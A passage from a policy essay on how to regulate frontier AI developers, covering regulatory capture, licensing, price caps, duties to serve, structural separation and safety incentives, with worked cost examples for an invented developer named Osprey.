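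The public rarely outbids companies for influence over a regulator, because its losses are spread across so many people. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new developers and raises AI prices by $2 billion a year. Four companies sharing that gain would get $500 million each, enough to afford a large lobbying office, while 100 million customers would pay $20 each, which hardly justifies the time it takes to read the rule.

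Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s. States with many farm lorries tended to allow heavier loads. Limits tended to be lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so were most exposed to competition from lorries. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results.

The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares on American airlines from 1938 and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a big national airline). The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson, applies this record to AI. Passengers paid more on routes where the Board controlled fares than on flights within California, where it did not. In 1974 the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while the 399-mile flight from Boston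 to Washington cost about $42.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the main developers slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused Amodei of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. Sacks also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

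Erickson adds that audits are a fixed cost. A $50 million audit would cost Anthropic 0.3 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would cost a start-up with yearly revenue of $500 million 10 per cent of that revenue. Erickson also notes that Amodei's essay does not mention product liability, which would cost a company more if its products did more harm.

### How far the argument goes

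Sacks is right that rivals who agree to slow down could form a cartel. A statute that set the same conditions for every developer would make such an agreement unnecessary. The charge about METR, if true, is a reason for the government to choose the evaluator.

The fixed cost of audits and tests is a problem, and exempting small companies only delays it. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this cost to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. A levy on the whole industry could pay for a newcomer's first few reviews.

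The companies' positions are limited evidence for or against a regulator. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea of a FINRA-style regulator, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Stigler would expect the leading companies to want regulation that protects them from competitors, but they would also ask for rules if they thought their models were dangerous and did not trust one another to be careful.

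The airline case also depends on the Board's powers. A new airline had to prove that the public needed it, and existing airlines could argue against this. Congress ended those controls after 1978 but kept safety certificates, and dozens of new airlines started flying. An AI statute should likewise forbid the regulator from considering whether the market needs another developer. Most large airlines had opposed deregulation, so they did not fully control policy even in the industry Stigler's followers cite most often.

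In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, several scholars argue that critics diagnose capture too easily, often without showing that the industry caused the policy or that the policy hurt the public. In the economist Sam Peltzman's 1976 revision of Stigler's theory, politicians want support from customers as well as companies, so regulated prices usually end up between the competitive and monopoly levels.

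Capture can also happen without an agency. Transformer describes the June decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Companies with friends in the White House can influence such a decision without filing anything that a rival or a judge could read.

### Designs that make capture harder

Fees can give a regulator a steadier income. The FTC expects them to cover 71 per cent of its $426.7 million request for 2027, though Congress still sets the total. Most of the fee money comes from merger filings, which fall when companies do fewer deals. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stronger protection by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to take the next instalment. An AI statute should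 therefore fix the levy and require the regulator to run a minimum number of tests.

It helps if the regulator publishes its reasons, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. A regulator that hears mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI may adopt their views even if no one acts corruptly. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company. It proposes the ordinary federal procedure of publishing a draft rule, taking comments and explaining the final rule. The regulator could also publicly list its meetings with developers.

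Most states pay a consumer advocate to argue against utilities in rate cases. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that commissions in states with an advocate generally allowed utilities lower returns. If an advocate persuaded a regulator to cut the return on Osprey's $40 billion rate base by half a percentage point, customers would save $200 million a year, many times the cost of the advocate's office. An advocate in licensing cases would need engineers as well as lawyers, and should be able to appeal an approval.

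Limits on moving between regulator and industry are harder to get right. For a year after leaving the government, a senior federal bank examiner may not work for a bank he or she supervised. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. An AI regulator needs people who have trained frontier models, and many of them will want to return to that work. A one-year ban on joining a company they reviewed, with pay for the year, would do much less harm than a lifetime ban that kept good engineers away.

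### What a new mandate takes to carry out

After a statute passes, the regulator may have to write many rules to implement it. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone networks to competition, and the FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to implement it, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). The FCC already had lawyers, economists and decades of experience with the industry. Even after recent cuts, it expects to have 1,294 staff in 2027 and spend $531 million on salaries and expenses, according to TV Technology's *FCC Plans Spending, Regulatory Fee Revenue Reductions in FY 2027*.

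Congress gave the FCC six months to write the main rules on local competition, and the agency met the deadline in August 1996. An appeals court suspended the pricing rules that October. In 1999 the Supreme Court restored the FCC's authority over pricing but rejected its list of the equipment that telephone companies had to share with rivals. Courts struck down later versions of the list in 2002 and 2004, and lasting rules took effect only in March 2005. By then AT&T had stopped seeking new household customers for local service and had agreed to sell itself to SBC, one of the regional companies created by the Bell breakup.

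Brookings still favours an independent expert agency for AI, and wants it to start by guaranteeing fair access to computing power and models. But nine years is too long to wait for the rules under an AI law, given that OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model nine years before December 2026.

Suppose an AI statute also needs 100 proceedings, and each takes ten people one year. To finish in three years, the regulator would need more than 330 people for the proceedings, in addition to the 370 experts testing models. Congress can reduce the number of proceedings by settling more questions in the statute, such as the spending threshold, the review deadline and the minimum notice for retiring a model. It could let the regulator change these later, and let interim rules apply while companies challenge them in court.

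A new agency can open sooner than the telephone history suggests. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, with many staff transferred from other regulators. Its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. On the same schedule, an AI agency created by a law passed in January 2027 would open in January 2028, and its main rules would take effect in mid-2030. CAISI would need interim power to delay dangerous releases, and the money to use it, from the day the law passed.

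## Combining the instruments

A regulator that can use all four instruments still has to choose which to combine, because each changes how the others work. In some combinations the instruments cancel each other out, and a few combinations make a company do the opposite of what the legislature wanted.

### Prices, entry and favouritism

A licence can create the market power that a price cap then has to control. This happens mainly when the regulator refuses the leader's followers, or when the cost of applying deters them. The wait for approval matters less, because if every new model waits 90 days, a developer six months behind the leader stays six months behind. Open-weight models matter most here, because they limit what the leaders can charge but also face the strictest safety tests. If the regulator refused the only free model close to Kestrel's, Kestrel could raise its prices the next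 day. The regulator should still refuse dangerous models, but its economists should check prices in that market after each refusal.

Licensing also helps careful companies compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. If licensing requires all of them to pass the same tests, a careful developer loses less by testing thoroughly.

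A price cap can worsen a developer's favouritism towards its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model and also competes with the companies that buy it. The developer can give those companies slower or less reliable service than it gives its own application, which wins it some of their customers but loses it some access sales. A cap that lowers the price of access makes those lost sales matter less.

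For example, suppose that slowing down a rival coding tool would cost Kestrel $100 million in token sales, $60 million of which is profit. Customers who switched to Kestrel's own coding assistant would bring in only $40 million of profit, so Kestrel leaves the rival alone. If a cap then cuts the token price by 30 per cent, the same tokens bring in only $30 million of profit, and slowing the rival down becomes profitable. A cap on the price of access therefore needs an equal-treatment duty alongside it. Besanson's model has only one developer, and the incentive is weaker where customers can easily move to another.

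Price caps also affect the duty to serve when computing power is short. If customers would pay $6 per million tokens and the cap is $4.40, they will ask for more than the company can supply. The rationing plan then determines who gets served instead of the price, and the company can more easily excuse refusing a customer it dislikes.

### Serving and refusing

A developer can be punished under its licence for serving dangerous customers and under a duty to serve for refusing safe ones, so what it does depends on which penalty it expects to be larger. Suppose a developer's software flags 1,000 biology laboratories as suspicious and only one of them is dangerous. If the developer could lose its licence for serving that one and faces no penalty for refusing the other 999, it will refuse them all. If each wrongful refusal brings a $1 million fine and nobody is likely to trace an attack back to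 the model, it will probably serve them all.

The simplest solution is for the licensing regulator to approve Kestrel's refusal rules when it approves the model. Kestrel would then satisfy both duties by following those rules, and the safety-refusal test would settle individual disputes. If a different agency enforces each duty, the statute has to specify whose decision prevails.

Besanson suggests three further conditions for a developer that restricts its best model to selected partners. The developer should publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and say what would have to happen before a wider release. He judged in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos programme met these conditions, partly because its partners included competitors such as Google and Microsoft.

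Suspending a licence creates a similar conflict, since it can cut off hospitals that did nothing wrong. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, customers lost the model for 18 days. A licence could require the developer to keep an older, approved model ready for customers who cannot switch quickly. This would cost the developer little, and the regulator would find it easier to suspend a dangerous model if doing so didn't shut down a hospital's records system.

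### Separation and the money behind a licence

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* describes several kinds of structural separation. Congress could keep cloud companies out of the market for models, keep model developers out of related markets, or stop chip designers from investing in developers. Each would remove a motive for favouritism, so regulators would have less to do to enforce an equal-treatment rule. But a separated cloud company could still drop a customer at short notice, so the duty to give notice would remain useful.

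Separation also helps with price regulation. When one company owns both a cloud and a model, the price one division charges the other is only an accounting entry. After separation, it is a contract price that a regulator can compare with what other customers pay.

Separating a developer from its parent company could leave it without enough money to meet its licence obligations. A licence requires spending on security, testing and staff, and it may require the developer to pay for damage. American law requires a company that owns a bank to serve as a source of financial strength for it, and a licence could similarly require Google to guarantee Gemini's obligations. If Gemini became a separate company with $10 billion of its own, it would have no parent to guarantee them, and it could lose no more than $10 billion however much damage it caused. A law that orders separation should therefore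 set a minimum level of capital for the new developer and let it raise the money before the sale.

### Rewarding growth while trying to slow it

Cost-of-service regulation conflicts with any licence meant to slow AI development because, as Averch and Johnson pointed out, it can let a company earn extra profit by building more. Unregulated developers also want more chips, but they lose money if the chips sit idle. Under cost-of-service rules, customers may have to pay for the idle chips.

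A licence that limited training compute would take away this profit, giving the company a new reason to lobby against it. The price regulator could reduce the conflict by refusing any return on computing power above what the licence allows. It would be simpler not to use cost-of-service regulation while the government is trying to slow development.

Limiting how quickly developers may expand would also affect prices. If demand keeps growing under the limit, the companies that already have the most capable models can charge more. A government that slows development may therefore need a price cap or a tax on the extra profit, even if neither was necessary before.

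### Does less profit mean less safety?

The most serious objection to price caps is that a company with less money will spend less on safety. Two industries provide good evidence on this, but the findings seem at first to conflict.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The result held when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the safer flights.

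The link was strongest at the smaller airlines in the study, while the largest showed no clear effect. Rose could study near-accidents and other incidents only from 1981 to 1986. In that period, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reports at small airlines, but higher margins went with more reports at large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely.

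A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent performance, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Managers just short of a target may be the most tempted to save on maintenance.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied what happened when price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Hausman compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved, although some policymakers had expected the new owners to neglect it. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports fewer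 fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity.

Some of this result is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the unplanned shutdowns, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in data from before 2008 or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest reading is that removing price regulation did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous, and may have made them safer.

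Rose's results are about whether a company can afford safety. An airline that is short of money may postpone maintenance or hire less experienced crews. Hausman's results are about what an accident costs the company. Independent owners sold their reactors' power at market prices and made a large profit every day a reactor ran, so a shutdown was very expensive. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less to lose. The independent owners had both the money to maintain their reactors and a strong reason to do so.

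A price cap leaves an AI company with less money and reduces what it loses when the regulator suspends its model. If a cap takes $6 billion a year off a developer's revenue, each day of suspension costs the developer about $16 million less. Fines would have to rise to make up for the weaker penalty.

Hausman's mechanism also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen may keep working perfectly for every other customer, so its developer loses no sales unless someone orders it to stop selling the model. The licence therefore has to impose the loss that a reactor's owner suffers automatically. Hausman adds that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to close. AI models often have only a year of sales ahead of them, so inspectors should watch models that are close to retirement.

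Neither study measured catastrophes. Rose counted crashes. Hausman assumed that small failures become more common when the risk of a large one rises, and nobody knows whether this is true of AI. Rose's finding about large airlines may not apply either, because frontier developers are large but do not yet face inspections comparable to those airlines face.

### Paying for safety under a price cap

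*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary AI errors, such as bad legal advice from a travel company's chatbot. In the model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, so a safer AI is worth more to them, but the developer gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. A developer with less bargaining power therefore invests less in safety.

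Suppose the developer has to collect four times as much safety data to do its customers twice as much good, and the customers also do some safety training of their own. Halving the developer's bargaining power then cuts its safety investment by about three-quarters. In the model, these customers do enough extra training to make up the shortfall, but if customers rely entirely on the developer, the final product becomes less safe. Tsoy does not study price caps, but a cap would probably act much like a loss of bargaining power. It would do the most harm to customers that cannot retrain a model themselves, such as small hospitals. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, which the developer has even less incentive to reduce because the victims are often not its customers.

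Cost-of-service regulation can fund safety by letting a company add the expense to its prices. But its bias towards capital favours some kinds of safety over others. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* gives the example of trimming trees near power lines, an operating cost on which power companies earn no profit. Under the same rules, an AI company would prefer a secure new data centre to a team of people trying to break its models, even if the team prevented more harm.

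A formula cap has the opposite problem, because the company keeps whatever it saves by dismissing the team. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) reviews the evidence on such schemes and finds that they have cut costs substantially, but have improved service mainly where they included explicit payments for quality. Hawaii, for instance, penalises power companies whose service falls well below its past level.

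Payments for AI safety should depend on tests that the regulator runs itself. A bonus for reporting few incidents would reward a company for hiding them, and Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones. The regulator could put the cost of meeting licence conditions in a separate account. Customers would pay that cost in full, and the company would return any money it did not spend. Congress should tell the price regulator to accept any cost the licence requires. Otherwise one agency could order a $500 million security upgrade and another could refuse to let the company recover the money through its prices.

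### Four packages for one company

Sitaraman notes that public utility regulation never took the same form in every industry, so Congress can choose how much of it to apply. For example, Osprey, the large invented developer, sells 10 quadrillion tokens a year at $5 per million, for $50 billion in revenue. Its operating costs are $30 billion. If its chips and models last four years, depreciation is $10 billion and its profit is $10 billion, a 25 per cent return on its $40 billion of capital.

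About 200 software companies spend $12 billion a year on Osprey's model to run coding tools that compete with Osprey's own. Three thousand hospitals spend $8 billion a year and would need a year to replace the model, but their contracts let Osprey end service with 60 days' notice. The remaining customers can switch within two weeks. Osprey also owns its data centres, which contain $25 billion of chips.

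| Package | Extra cost per year | Who gains | Who pays | What the regulator must know | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety licence alone | $0.7 billion | The public | Osprey, and customers if prices rise | Whether the tests find dangerous faults | It approves a dangerous model, or keeps out safe rivals |
| Licence with access duties | $1.2 billion | The public, hospitals and coding companies | Osprey, and customers if prices rise | Also who cannot switch, and how Osprey treats each customer | Osprey disguises favouritism as safety |
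| Charter with separation | $2.7 billion | The public and coding companies | Osprey's shareholders, and customers if prices rise | Also where one layer ends and what each part is worth | The sale takes years and leaves a weaker developer |
| Full utility regulation | $1.2 billion, plus any waste | The public and all customers, if the cap is right | Osprey's shareholders | Also every major cost, how long assets last and future demand | The cap is too high to matter or too low to pay for research |

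The licence costs $500 million a year for extra testing and security, and it delays a new model by 30 days. If that model will bring in half of Osprey's revenue, the delay costs about $200 million in interest if sales are only postponed, or around $2 billion if they are lost. At the lower delay cost, the licence is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by at least 0.07 percentage points, though it does not help the hospitals.

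Access duties add about $500 million, mostly for spare chips to meet the quality standard. An abrupt withdrawal that cost each hospital $2 million would cost $6 billion in total. Even without counting harm to patients or the benefit to the coding companies, the duties would pay for themselves if they prevented a withdrawal that had an 8 per cent chance of happening each year. Osprey could save most of the money by keeping spare capacity only for customers who cannot switch.

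The charter would require Osprey to sell its data centres and its coding assistant. Suppose the new owner of the data centres wants a return five percentage points higher than Osprey's investors did, which adds $1.25 billion a year in costs, and coordination that used to happen inside one company adds another $750 million. The $2 billion total is a sixth of what the coding companies spend on access, so the sale would be justified only if favouritism were badly hurting them or their customers. The hospitals again gain nothing unless the charter also requires notice.

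Full utility regulation combines the licence and the access duties with a price cap. On the four-year assumption, Osprey needs $44 billion, plus $1 billion for the new testing and access costs. The cap is therefore $4.50, which saves customers $5 billion a year. If weaker cost control adds 12 per cent to operating costs, as happened with coal, the saving falls by $3.6 billion.

However, the cap could be anywhere from $4.50 to $7.50 under the earlier estimates of how long the assets last, and Osprey now charges $5. The regulator could do all this work and set a cap of $5 or more, which would save customers nothing. It could also set a cap of $4.50 when the true cost is $5.50, which would leave Osprey unable to pay for its next model.

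For Osprey, a licence with access duties looks best. It deals with the danger and the hospitals' dependence at less than half the extra cost of separation, and does not require the regulator to guess how long a model will last. It is weakest at protecting the coding companies, because Osprey still gains by favouring its own tool. Separation would be better if audits kept finding favouritism. Price control would become attractive if Osprey's rivals fell behind and its price rose to $9, well above even the highest estimate of its costs.

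### What to adopt first, and when to stop

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the US restrictions of June 2026 as a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A licensing statute that set deadlines, required reasons for decisions and allowed appeals would therefore replace an existing form of control. It should come before the other instruments because a dangerous release is the hardest mistake to reverse.

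The same law should require developers to keep standard accounts of their costs and service quality. This is cheap, and if the regulator needs to set a price cap in three years, it will have three years of figures to use. It would need them even for a formula cap, because it has to choose the starting price and the expected improvement in efficiency.

| Instrument | Start when | Relax or end when |
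|---|---|---|
| Registration, accounts and a power to block releases | Now | Companies no longer develop frontier models |
| Full licence | A model might help cause mass casualties, or its developer wants to publish powerful weights | Equally capable free models have been available for a year and the review no longer reduces the danger |
| Service duties | Customers need longer to switch than the notice they receive | Nine in ten dependent customers can switch within the notice period |
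| Cap on stakes, separate subsidiaries | A large supplier of computing power owns part of a developer or competes with one | Developers have several suppliers without such conflicts |
| Forced separation | Audits find repeated favouritism after fines | The sale is complete, but limits on buying back remain |
| Price cap | No close rival has appeared for a year, and the price exceeds the highest reasonable estimate of full cost | A close rival appears, or after two years unless the regulator proves the case again |

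For service duties, a regulator can also watch for developers that offer generous access until customers depend on it, then tighten the terms. Besanson and Celani's *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) calls this pattern "open early / closed late".

Besanson would impose neutrality rules on a provider only if its customers depend heavily on the service, it competes with them in several markets, they cannot easily switch, and there is evidence that it treats them worse than its own business. He argues that any one of these conditions alone would cover too many companies. Requiring all four is sensible for demanding duties, but not for a duty to give notice, which a hospital needs even if its supplier has never favoured anyone. Besanson also concludes that Google and OpenAI already meet all four conditions, but his figures for how badly the two companies treat competitors come from assumptions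 rather than measurements, so they do not yet justify imposing the rules.

An audit could supply the missing evidence. The regulator would send identical requests through a developer's own application and through the access it sells to others, at the same time of day, for several months. It would compare speed, errors and length limits, and would have to allow for harmless differences, such as extra instructions that the developer's application adds to each request. If a gap remained after that, the developer would have to explain it. Besanson treats separation as a last resort because it destroys the savings a company makes by running both businesses together.

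Ending one kind of regulation can require new rules. Brookings describes how the Telecommunications Act of 1996 moved the FCC from managing monopolies to refereeing among competitors. An AI regulator that lifted a price cap because a rival had appeared might need to spend more time on equal-treatment rules, so that the old leader could not shut the rival out.

Formula caps suit this kind of transition best. They spread widely in American telecommunications but not in electricity, and *The disparate adoption of price cap regulation* suggests that limited competition in power lines was part of the reason. In AI, a formula cap makes more sense as a temporary measure while rivals catch up than as a permanent way to regulate a monopoly.

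Competition should not end the licensing requirement. Five equally good developers may keep each other's prices down, but each of them could still release a dangerous model. A regulator should relax licensing when the danger has fallen or when the licence review no longer makes a difference, regardless of prices.

### Antitrust, liability, taxes and public AI

Antitrust law can already deal with cartels, mergers and some kinds of favouritism, even if no legislature foresaw the problem. But Besanson estimates that a case takes five to ten years. Utility-style regulation can also weaken antitrust. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court was reluctant to let a customer bring an antitrust claim over access to telephone networks, partly because the FCC already regulated that access. A new statute should state explicitly that complying with the regulator does not exempt a company from antitrust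 law.

Liability works better alongside a licence than instead of one. The Price-Anderson Act requires owners of American nuclear plants to insure against accidents that harm people outside the plant, and to make further payments after an accident. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) found that raising those payments would give owners a stronger reason to install safety systems quickly. The cover at the time was about $660 million per plant. Even a hundred times that amount would pay for less than a tenth of a trillion-dollar disaster, so liability alone would give an AI developer too little financial reason to prevent one.

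A licence should not protect a developer from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties real consequences. A court could treat compliance with the licence as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. Remaining liable would also give developers a reason to report dangers that the regulator's tests missed.

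Taxes can share out AI profits without setting prices. If a model lasts four years, Osprey earns $6 billion more than a 10 per cent return, and a 50 per cent tax on the excess would raise $3 billion. Customers would still pay $5 per million tokens, and tax officials would still have to decide how long a model lasts. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that data-centre developers pay local communities each year for every megawatt-hour the developers use. Electricity use is easier to measure than profit, and the payments would make growth more expensive, whereas an allowed return on capital would reward it.

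Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government acquire shares in AI companies. The public would receive part of the profit without anyone having to define a fair price. But a government that owned a quarter of a company would lose money whenever its own regulator suspended that company's licence. If Congress adopts both share ownership and licensing, it should keep the shares in a fund that has no contact with the regulator.

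A publicly owned AI service would give customers an alternative without controlling private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the government should build data centres, organise public data and hire people to develop its own models. They also want utility-style rules for private companies. They consider the existing federal pilot, which gives researchers computing power and data, too small and not truly public.

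A public service would probably struggle to match frontier models, and taxpayers would bear the cost of failed ones. But a hospital may need a reliable model more than it needs the newest one. Sitaraman and Pascal also expect the government's own engineers to be better at judging what private companies sell it. A public developer would learn how much it costs to train and serve a model, and how long a model stays useful. A price regulator would find these figures the hardest to get from Osprey.
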